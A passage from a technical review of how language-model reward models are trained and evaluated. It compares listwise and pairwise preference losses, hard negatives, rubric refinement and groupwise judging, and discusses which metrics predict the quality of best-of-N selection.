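A GPT-5 model then compared each method's answers to 805 prompts with those of a model trained only by imitation. CRPO had a higher win rate than DPO with imitation for all 15 combinations of model and language, averaging 59.1% compared with 49.1%.

Much of this gain probably comes from comparing answers across languages. The DPO baseline trained on English pairs and target-language pairs, but never compared answers across the two. CRPO did make these comparisons, which taught it directly not to reply in English. On English prompts, where this doesn't help, the same models had average win rates of 60.1% for CRPO and 58.6% for DPO.

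The researchers also tried giving all pairs equal weight, which reduced the win rate noticeably. They attribute the drop to the loss of the language hierarchy and a return of the bias towards English, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of emphasizing the best response.

Their test of different gains is more informative, because it kept the responses and the loss the same. With the standard exponential gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the gap between the best two responses is four times the gap between the worst two. With the gains they chose, 9, 7, 5 and 4, it is twice as large. On Llama-3-8B, the flatter gains did better in four of the five languages, by 1 to 2.5 points, but worse in Swahili, by about 4. They averaged 63.5%, compared with 63.0% for the standard gains.

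A third setting ranked the good English answer below the weak answer in the prompt's language, and still averaged 62.5%. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Neither weighting the top of the ranking more steeply nor changing the order of the middle two responses seems to have mattered much.

A listwise loss without top weighting did very badly in the same study. PRO, an earlier method that applies the ListMLE formula to a policy, won 7% to 25% of comparisons across three languages and two models. CRPO won 52% to 68% in the same settings, and the DPO baseline won 27% to 60%. Lee and colleagues attribute CRPO's better results to its emphasis on the top of the ranking. However, PRO also lost heavily to a model trained only by imitation, which suggests that something went wrong in PRO's training, since a mild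 difference in emphasis is unlikely to explain such a large failure.

### Better labels, more responses or a better loss

A ranking loss may also get credit for an improvement that comes from imitating better responses. CRPO's objective weights imitation at 0.8 and ranking at 0.2. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) also combines the two, and its experiments let readers compare the effect of the loss with the effect of the labels.

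The researchers took questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and ranked the eight answers by quality. One method, DPO, used only the best and worst answers. The other trained the model to imitate the best answer and applied a ranking penalty to all pairs, with a larger weight on pairs further apart in quality. The rankings came from judgments by the model itself or a larger model, the model's confidence in each token, or random numbers. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

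| Source of ranking | Arithmetic, best–worst pair | Arithmetic, all pairs plus imitation | GSM8K, best–worst pair | GSM8K, all pairs plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 16.3 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Model's own judgments | 14.0 | 21.2 | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Larger model's judgments | – | – | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| Random | – | – | 67.7 | 64.6 |

Before this training, the model scored 10.6% on arithmetic and 67.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Ordinary imitation of correct answers raised these scores to 19.4% and 68.1%.

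Using all the pairs improved results on arithmetic but worsened them on GSM8K, whatever the source of the ranking. Results on GSM8K worsened most with the model's own judgments, which tended to disagree with the larger model's there (a rank correlation of −0.2). Hiss and colleagues suggest that fitting all eight ranks amplifies a systematic error more than training on only the top and bottom ranks would. The value of a longer list therefore depends on how accurate its labels are.

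Better labels affected GSM8K accuracy more than the choice of method did. Accuracy rose by 14.9 points for the method that used all pairs and by 6.2 points for DPO when labels from the larger model replaced the model's own judgments. With the larger model's labels, the two methods differed by 5.2 points.

The combined method beat ordinary imitation by almost ten points on arithmetic, but the ranking penalty may have contributed little to that gain. The combined method also used the model's confidence to choose the best answer to imitate, which ordinary imitation did not do, and this choice could explain the improvement. On GSM8K, the ranking penalty had a weight of only 0.1. Removing the penalty while still imitating the same top-ranked answer would separate the two effects.

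The studies differ in how much they hold fixed besides the loss:

| Comparison | What else changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: listwise or pairwise reward model | More conversations per update | Listwise ahead by about 1.5 points |
| Choi and colleagues: ListNet or pairs from the same kind of lists | ListNet used invented score gaps | Pairwise ahead by 8 to 13 points on average |
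| Katkuri and colleagues: Plackett-Luce or pairs, same ranking length | Each run collected its own images | No significant difference |
| Lee and colleagues: LambdaLoss or DPO | Comparisons across languages | LambdaLoss ahead by 10 points, or 1.5 in English |
| Lee and colleagues: steep or flatter gains | Nothing | Flatter ahead by 0.5 points |
| Hiss and colleagues: all pairs or best–worst pair, larger model's labels | Imitation of the best answer | Best–worst pair ahead by 5 points |

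The better-controlled comparisons give little evidence that more elaborate losses work better, but most are small, and several concern robots or policies trained without a reward model. None of these experiments trained a standard language-model reward model with an NDCG-weighted loss and then used it for reinforcement learning. That experiment would be the most useful test of the critics' proposal. It would have to compare the NDCG-weighted loss with a pairwise loss averaged over every pair in each list, use the same graded lists for both, and tune the length of training separately for each. Otherwise, better results from the NDCG-weighted loss could again be due to extra comparisons or faster learning.

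## Changing the comparisons instead of the loss

Changing the loss can't add information that the comparisons lack. If a reward model misorders its best responses because annotators seldom compared two of them, or overrates a bad response because nobody compared it with a better one, the direct remedy is to collect the missing comparisons. Search researchers do something similar when they train retrievers, the components that fetch candidate documents for a ranker to sort.

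### Hard negatives and judging bias

A retriever learns to score relevant passages above irrelevant ones, called negatives. A collection may hold millions of passages, so each training step uses only a few negatives. For a question about the population of Sydney, Nova Scotia, a passage on tax law is an easy negative. A passage on the population of Sydney, Australia, is a hard negative because it looks relevant but isn't. The retriever learns more from hard negatives, because the pairwise loss changes the model only slightly when the relevant passage already scores far above the negative.

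Engineers usually find hard negatives by running the current retriever and taking highly ranked passages that nobody has labelled relevant. Some of these passages are relevant, and training then teaches the retriever to rank them lower. Evaluation has the same weakness. The organizers of a search test collection can't have people judge every document, so they typically have them judge only those that earlier systems ranked highly, and count the rest as irrelevant. A new system that finds relevant documents outside this pool gets a lower score for returning them.

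Reward models have a related problem, because their comparisons come from responses that earlier policies generated. A reward model extrapolates scores for unfamiliar responses rather than scoring them low by default, and optimization favors the responses whose scores are too high.

Looking for hard negatives can find these mistakes with few annotations. In the earlier example, a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses. A random pair has a 2% chance of including one of them. If a developer samples 64 responses and has an annotator check only the highest-scored one, the chance that it is one of them is 47%. Comparing that response with an ordinary one would then provide the needed correction. Comparing two excellent responses serves a different purpose, so evidence for one practice doesn't necessarily support the other.

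### Retrieval methods applied to a policy

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as a retriever that searches the space of possible responses, and the reward model as the ranker that sorts the results. In each round of its method, LarPO, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a fixed reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking through the same implicit score as DPO. The experiments therefore test retrieval practices only on the policy.

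One experiment on hard negatives trained a model on GSM8K problems by pairing correct answers with four kinds of negative. The easiest was a response to an unrelated prompt, followed by a response to a different maths problem. The two hardest were wrong answers to the same problem, sampled at temperatures of 1 and 0.7. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so it produces the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Accuracy after training rose with each increase in difficulty. In chat experiments, however, very low temperatures made the preferred and rejected responses hard to tell apart, and results got worse.

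Longer candidate lists also helped, with diminishing returns between four and ten responses. Keeping the responses from all earlier rounds raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 66.6% to 72.5%. When the benchmark adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so most of the extra wins probably came from longer answers.

Jin and colleagues also compared losses and concluded that listwise ones generally do best. But they used two responses per prompt for the pairwise loss and four for the others. Their "LambdaRank" loss also leaves out the NDCG weights, so it is the ordinary pairwise loss summed over several pairs. It still beat the two-response version on length-adjusted win rate, by 43.8% to 41.4% with Gemma2-2b and by 40.3% to 36.4% with Mistral-7b. This is evidence that more comparisons help, but not that top weighting does. ListMLE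 did better still on Gemma (49.8%) but not on Mistral (38.0%).

The choice of reward model mattered more than the loss. Switching to a stronger reward model raised the adjusted win rate in all six combinations of loss and starting model, by 7.6 points on average. Under the same reward model, the win rates for different losses differed by at most 5.7 points.

### Rubrics refined on better responses

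In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem about high-scoring responses, then try to improve the rewards for those responses. The policy rarely produces excellent responses, so they collect some from stronger models and use them to write better rubrics.

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. It then sees two responses to the prompt and revises the rubric to tell them apart. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the repeated version, a pool of responses is scored with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 revises it to separate the top two. The "diverse" pool had responses from 16 leading models.

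For one medical prompt, two great responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric included a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response met it, and that response scored 25 out of 27 while the other scored 22.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The reward was the weighted share of criteria an answer met, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size. The table gives win rates in percent and scores on HealthBench and PRBench-Finance, two benchmarks with expert-curated criteria.

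| Training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | HealthBench | Finance | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 0.172 | 5.8 | 0.174 |
| Imitation of great responses | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 0.300 | 26.0 | 0.222 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
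| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 | 0.296 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

Every step from one good pair onwards improved every measure. Some of these gains are small and could be due to chance, since a win rate near 35% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The total gain over the initial rubric, 5 to 13 points, is harder to attribute to chance. But the experiment has no version with four good pairs, so it can't separate the benefit of great responses from the benefit of revising the rubric four times.

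Refining the rubric also delayed overoptimization. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubric or one refined on a single pair peaked early, then fell quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained with a rubric refined on four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses, with a stronger one from Qwen3-8B and a weaker one from the untrained policy.

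| Rubric | Stronger responses | Weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

One great pair helped mainly with the stronger responses, as intended. Ties counted as errors, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. Adding diversity slightly lowered accuracy on the stronger responses but produced the better policy, so this accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

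The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the responses. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. The gains on HealthBench and PRBench-Finance are better evidence of real improvement, since GPT-4.1 did not write their criteria.

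Another experiment is the most relevant to whether to collect different comparisons. The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on GPT-4.1's comparisons of health responses.

| Source of reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |
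| Rubric, four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training only on pairs of great responses from Gemini gave a worse reward model than training on pairs from the policy. Using both raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned superficial features that appeal to the judge. Judging bias is a simpler explanation for the weak result with Gemini's pairs alone, because that reward model was not trained on the kind of response it had to score. New comparisons among excellent responses should therefore supplement, not replace, comparisons from the current policy.

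It is less clear from this result whether rubrics or reward models work better. GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubrics, and it probably understands text much better than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model was also trained on only about 5,000 pairs of each kind. The researchers acknowledge that other teams have trained good reward models on stronger models' responses with far more data.

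### Recording how strong a preference is

A developer can also get more from each comparison by recording how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Direct ratings take extra effort, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signs of strength, such as a quick decision or agreement among several annotators. These signs are hard to compare across people, since a slow annotator may take longer over an easy choice than a fast one takes over a hard choice. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the relative order of these signs within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator.

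The method ranks comparisons instead of responses. Let s be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The comparisons in a group run from the strongest preference, with gap s₁, to the weakest, with gap s_k, and an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero comes last. The loss is the Plackett-Luce loss for this ranking:

loss = −Σᵢ log( e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sᵢ₊₁) + … + e^(s_k) + 1) )

The 1 comes from the imaginary comparison, since e^0 = 1. It penalizes negative gaps, so the model still learns which response won. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. With two comparisons, the loss is 0.72 if the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker a gap of 1, but 1.53 if the gaps are swapped. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases.

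In simulations where response times did reflect preference strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per comparison, the results depended on the sign of strength:

- Ranking by agreement among annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs.
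- Ranking by the strength that annotators stated added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to record reasons and other ratings.

The 30% saving is smaller than it sounds, because measuring agreement takes several annotations per pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also use agreement if it trains on the share of votes for each response, but the main comparison did not include such a model. Including one would show whether the gain comes from the ranking method or from the extra labels.

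Kaufmann and colleagues tested trained policies only on four simulated control tasks. Policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error. The method also doesn't target the top of the ranking, because a strong preference can separate two poor responses as easily as two good ones.

### Judging responses together

A generative judge can score each response in a separate call, compare the responses in pairs, or evaluate the whole group at once. The judge may apply a slightly different standard in each separate call. When it evaluates the group together, it applies one standard and can detect differences that are visible only side by side.

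Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads a written principle, a prompt and all the responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. The team compares how the three approaches scale with the number of responses, n. The table adds the number of calls needed for groups of 10 and 32 responses.

| Approach | Calls | 10 responses | 32 responses | Total tokens grow with |
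|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | n | 10 | 32 | n |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 496 | n² |
| Whole group | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |

Judging the group together saves much more computation compared with judging pairs than compared with scoring each response separately, because the judge still has to read every response. Comparing each response with one fixed reference, as StepFun does, also keeps the number of comparisons from growing quadratically.

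When Yu and colleagues split their training lists into pairs, the judge's accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. That benchmark consists of ranked lists, so it probably favours a judge trained on lists. Their training reward also penalized a reversed pair more when the true scores were further apart, and gave credit for identifying the top responses. Replacing these relative signals with credit for exact matches lowered accuracy to 78.2%.

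Right-or-wrong checks give every correct answer the same reward, a problem that Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) address with joint judging in *Prioritizing the Best*. In one of their examples, a model answering a question about an image derives −11 but writes 10 as its final answer and gets full reward because 10 is correct. For their groupwise ranking reward, a judge ranks only the responses with correct answers, allowing ties. A response's rank score is the share of the other correct responses that it beats, with ties counting as half. A correct response's reward is 1 plus its rank score minus the average rank score, and a wrong response's reward is 0. If A ranks first among four correct responses, B and C tie, and D ranks last, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5.

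They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tested it on 2,500 questions. "Reliable accuracy" counts only correct answers that the reasoning doesn't contradict.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reliable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus a learned model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a judge scoring each response alone | 53.8% | 52.3% |
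| Plus groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The judge's ranking was also more stable than its separate scores. When Jia and colleagues repeated the scoring four times on the same responses to 500 prompts, the average variance of a response's reward was 37.6% lower with groupwise ranking (0.016) than with separate scoring (0.026). Lower variance does not imply greater accuracy, however, since a judge that repeated the same mistake every time would have no variance.

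Joint judging may not explain the whole gain in reliable accuracy. The version with separate scoring also adds the judge's score of up to 1 for wrong answers, so a wrong answer with polished reasoning can earn as much as a correct one with poor reasoning. Groupwise ranking prevents this. A fairer test would give separate scores only to correct answers.

The team also tried four ways of turning ranks into rewards. Reliable accuracy varied only from 53.2% to 54.7%, and the evenly spaced scores described above did best. Two of the alternatives put most of the reward differences near the top of the ranking, so top weighting did not help here.

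### Cycles, order effects and changing groups

Judging every pair separately can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found cycles in 5% to 9% of groups of four responses, across several leading models. Flipping a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 62.5% of groups, so these judges were mostly consistent. Longer lists have more chances for a cycle, since four responses contain four trios and eight contain 56.

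A judge that produces fewer cycles can still be less accurate. One cautious prompt produced cycles in 2.3% of groups and was 76.8% accurate, while another prompt produced cycles in 6.7% of groups and was 85.7% accurate. Liu and colleagues explain that a cautious judge declares more ties, which leaves fewer comparisons that can contradict each other.

Their remedy is to find an ordering that contradicts few of the judge's comparisons, then discard the comparisons that conflict with it. Approximating the best such ordering takes less than a millisecond for up to eight responses. They then trained two policies that used rewards from the same judge in different ways. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, averaged over five runs.

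| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Each response alone | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Whole group ranked together | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| All pairs, conflicting comparisons removed | 52.9 | 52.5 |

Comparing every pair of responses worked better than ranking the group together, which was only slightly better than scoring each response alone. The method that takes the least work is therefore not necessarily the best. Removing the conflicting comparisons added about one point, roughly the spread between runs.

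A judge that ranks the whole group at once can't produce a cycle, because its output is a single ordering. But that ordering may depend on how the responses are arranged in the prompt. Yu and colleagues hide the names of the models that wrote the responses and shuffle the list, but they don't measure how much the order matters. Shuffling stops the judge from consistently favouring one model, but the errors remain as noise. If a judge picks the first of two responses 10% of the time regardless of quality, shuffling still leaves about 5% of pairs wrong. Averaging over several arrangements would reduce the noise but require more calls.

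Under the groupwise ranking reward, a response's score also depends on the rest of its group, so the same correct response may get 1.5 among weaker responses and 0.5 among stronger ones. This matters less for GRPO, which compares responses only within their group. But a developer who splits the responses into batches for best-of-64 can't safely compare the winners' scores across batches. Ranks also don't show how much better one response is than another, so unless the judge declares a tie, a trivial difference can affect the reward as much as a large one.

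Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, avoid this dependence by training a generative judge on pairs but having it score each response alone. For each training pair, the judge writes several critiques of each response, each with a score. In one version, a critique of the chosen response earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected response's scores that its own score exceeds, and critiques of the rejected response earn rewards for scoring it low. Once trained, the judge needs only one call per response. Song and colleagues report better policies than with pairwise judges, with much less computation. In *Voting with the Graph*, scoring responses alone did worst, but that judge was a general-purpose model without this training.

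## Which metrics predict the quality of best-of-N selection

A developer using best-of-N wants to know how good the chosen response will be. Pairwise accuracy gives only an indirect answer, because most pairs have no effect on which response wins. Several other measures are closer to the choice itself:

- **Best-of-K accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the best of K responses above all the others.
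- **Selection regret** is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the reward model picks, averaged over prompts.
- **Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)**, which comes from robotics, takes each response and finds the largest gap in true reward between it and any response that the model misorders with it. It then averages these gaps over all responses, counting zero where there is no mistake.
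- **Tail excess** is the average true reward of the highest-scored responses minus the average over all responses.

The next table applies them to the earlier example, in which five responses have true grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It includes the model that swaps the best two responses, the model that swaps the worst two, and a new model that gives the worst response the highest score but ranks the other four correctly.

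| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Worst scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 9/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Best-of-5 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection regret | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| MMRV | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Tail excess, top response | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Tail excess, top two responses | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Selection regret is what the user experiences, and most other metrics miss part of it. Best-of-5 accuracy gives a model zero whether it returns a grade-3 response or a grade-0 response. MMRV weights a mistake by its size but not its position, so it can't distinguish the two swaps. Tail excess depends on how many responses count as the top. When only the highest-scored response counts, it carries the same information as regret, but when the top two count, it has the same value for both swaps.

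Measuring regret requires knowing the true reward of the best response and the one picked, whereas measuring pairwise accuracy only requires someone to compare two responses. If pairwise accuracy predicts regret well enough, a developer doesn't need the more expensive true-reward labels.

### Picking one winner from four

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) shows that best-of-K accuracy is much stricter than pairwise accuracy. The benchmark contains 1,097 sets of four responses, which language models wrote in deliberately different styles. Each response has its own prompts, which make it the best of the four. When the task is to define "armed robbery", for example, one prompt asks for precise legal wording and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

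Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, but its best-of-4 accuracy was only 49.16%. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%, respectively. Some drop is inevitable, because the model must score the intended response above all three alternatives to get a set right. If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would give a best-of-4 accuracy of 34%. The model did better because its mistakes cluster. When it missed the intended response, an average of about 1.8 of the three alternatives scored at least as high.

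*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar drop for language models that judge research agents. They were less accurate at picking a verified run from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative. The drop alone doesn't show that choosing from a set exposes a new weakness, since each added alternative gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Best-of-4 accuracy, the stricter metric, also ranks reward models in almost the same order as pairwise accuracy. *RMGAP*'s main results give both accuracies for 15 combinations of model and scoring method, which form 105 pairs. The two metrics agree on which combination is better in 103 of them, and the combinations in the other two pairs differ by at most 0.2 points on either metric. However, the benchmark tests matching style to a request, and its responses come from seven different language models,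 whereas best-of-N usually chooses among samples from one policy.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

A test with four candidates can't show how well best-of-N works with 64 or 1,000. As N grows, the winner's score rises, so the result depends on whether a very high score is still evidence of quality. That depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N therefore keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors and eventually gets worse with heavy-tailed ones.

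Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct. The reward model scores each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response with a particular score is correct. The heavy-tailed errors in the table follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
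|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | >99.9% | 80% | 55% |

A wrong response needs an error of 5 to score 5, while a correct one needs an error of 4. With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a response with that score is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error about four times rarer at any size, so a higher score is no stronger evidence that the response is correct. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality.

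Larger values of N in best-of-N correspond to lower rows of this table. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11 when the heavy-tailed errors are of the same kind but somewhat larger.

Better overall accuracy delays the decline without preventing it. In simulations with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, the researchers varied the correlation between score and true reward. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N only from 12 to 32. Increasing N from there to 512 lowered true reward by 0.30, compared with 0.50 at the lower correlation. When the errors had heavy but much milder tails, true reward was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must fall eventually. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a given N can rule out a later decline, because the errors that cause it may be too rare to have appeared.

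### A controlled test on mathematics

Gui and colleagues tested whether real reward models fail in this way. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

Of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset, only Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 showed a statistically significant decline, and only when the question was left out. Follow-up tests of that case replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" or with a different problem. "Rank accuracy" here measures how well the scores order the whole set of answers.

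| Input to Tulu | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |

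The answer-only version may have failed because it put the answer where the reward model expects the user's message, which is an unfamiliar format. The missing question can't be the whole explanation, because Tulu still worked when a placeholder replaced the question.

Tail excess was correctly negative in the one case that failed, but ordinary rank accuracy puts the four versions in the same order. Rank accuracy does not fully predict failure either. On GSM8K without the question, Tulu's rank accuracy was even lower than in the failed case, at 56.9%, yet its best-of-N accuracy did not decline significantly.

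### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

The 65 pairings mentioned earlier, in which only code generation showed declines, come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public dataset that records which of 32 responses to each prompt are correct. Gui and colleagues paired 13 reward models with five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and calculated tail excess from the four highest-scored responses to each prompt.

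It was positive in 59 of the 65 pairings. All six negative values came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
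| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

For four of these models, picking a response at random would have been better than best-of-N at every N tested. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can fail too.

The wrong programs that got high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to run without a syntax error, and more likely to include a written explanation outside the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks. These are only associations, so they don't show what caused the high scores. Tail excess also varied with the model that wrote the programs. For Eurus, it was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

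Critics of pairwise training worry about failures like these, but measuring ordinary rank accuracy would have revealed them. All six models ordered the programs little better than chance, or worse, so none combined good overall accuracy with errors at the top of the ranking.

Gui and colleagues tested this more formally by splitting the prompts for each pairing in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they used that half to choose a smaller N, then checked whether it improved accuracy in the other half. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests. The smaller N clearly improved accuracy in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on a science task.

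They then compared how well different measures predicted those nine cases. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a measure gives a higher risk to a random case where a smaller N helped than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy had 0.972, a difference that was not statistically significant. A measure of the spread among the highest scores, which needs no correctness labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

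A measure built to focus on the highest-scored responses did no better than one that weights the whole pool. This is the strongest evidence against the view that evaluation has to focus on those responses. With only nine cases to predict, the test could have missed a modest advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

Tail excess gives some guidance about which N is risky, because a problem confined to the top 1% hardly affects best-of-4. But a developer with correctness labels for 32 responses per prompt can learn this more directly by calculating the expected accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to 32.

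### What a reported number guarantees

A metric can predict regret well without guaranteeing anything about it. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the largest regret that a scorer with a given correlation, pairwise accuracy or MMRV could cause.

Correlation predicts the quality of best-of-N selection poorly because small squared errors in the scores can cause much larger losses in true reward. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 0.8 and another has 0.6. A reward model that scores both 0.7 may return the worse one and lose 0.2, although its squared errors add up to only 0.02. In general, a loss of g requires a total squared error of only g²/2.

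A correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variation in true reward unexplained. That variation comes from all K responses to each prompt, but the unexplained part can fall entirely on the few that decide the winner. With more candidates, the same correlation therefore allows larger errors on those few responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the table gives the worst-case regret for each measure and the value that guarantees a regret of at most 0.05. The MMRV formula assumes no ties for first place.

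| Measure | Worst-case regret | Needed with 5 candidates | Needed with 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | at most √(K(1 − r²)/2) | 0.9995 | 0.99992 |
| Pairwise accuracy A | K(K − 1)(1 − A)/2 | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| MMRV v | Kv/2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing. Viola proves that a correlation of r guarantees nothing for K candidates unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing with 15 or more candidates, and neither does 0.95 with 32.

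MMRV gives a better guarantee than pairwise accuracy because it measures mistakes in the same units as regret. Dividing the grades in the five-response example by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, and both swaps then have an MMRV of 0.1. This guarantees that regret is at most 0.25, whereas their pairwise accuracy of 90% doesn't limit regret. The model with the top two responses swapped loses exactly 0.25, and the model with the bottom two swapped loses nothing.

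These are worst cases, in which every mistake falls where it does the most damage. Random errors do much less harm. Viola added random errors to nine published tables of results, most of them from robotics. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.08, the largest regret possible at the measured correlation was 31 times the average regret. At 0.01, it was 180 times the average, so the worst case overstated the losses more when the scorer was more accurate.

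### Predicting regret in best-of-32

Viola also tested which measures predict regret in practice, using best-of-32 on the PPE data. The test included the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues studied and a simple rule based on length, for a total of 14 scorers. Viola kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, about 500 for each of the five tasks.

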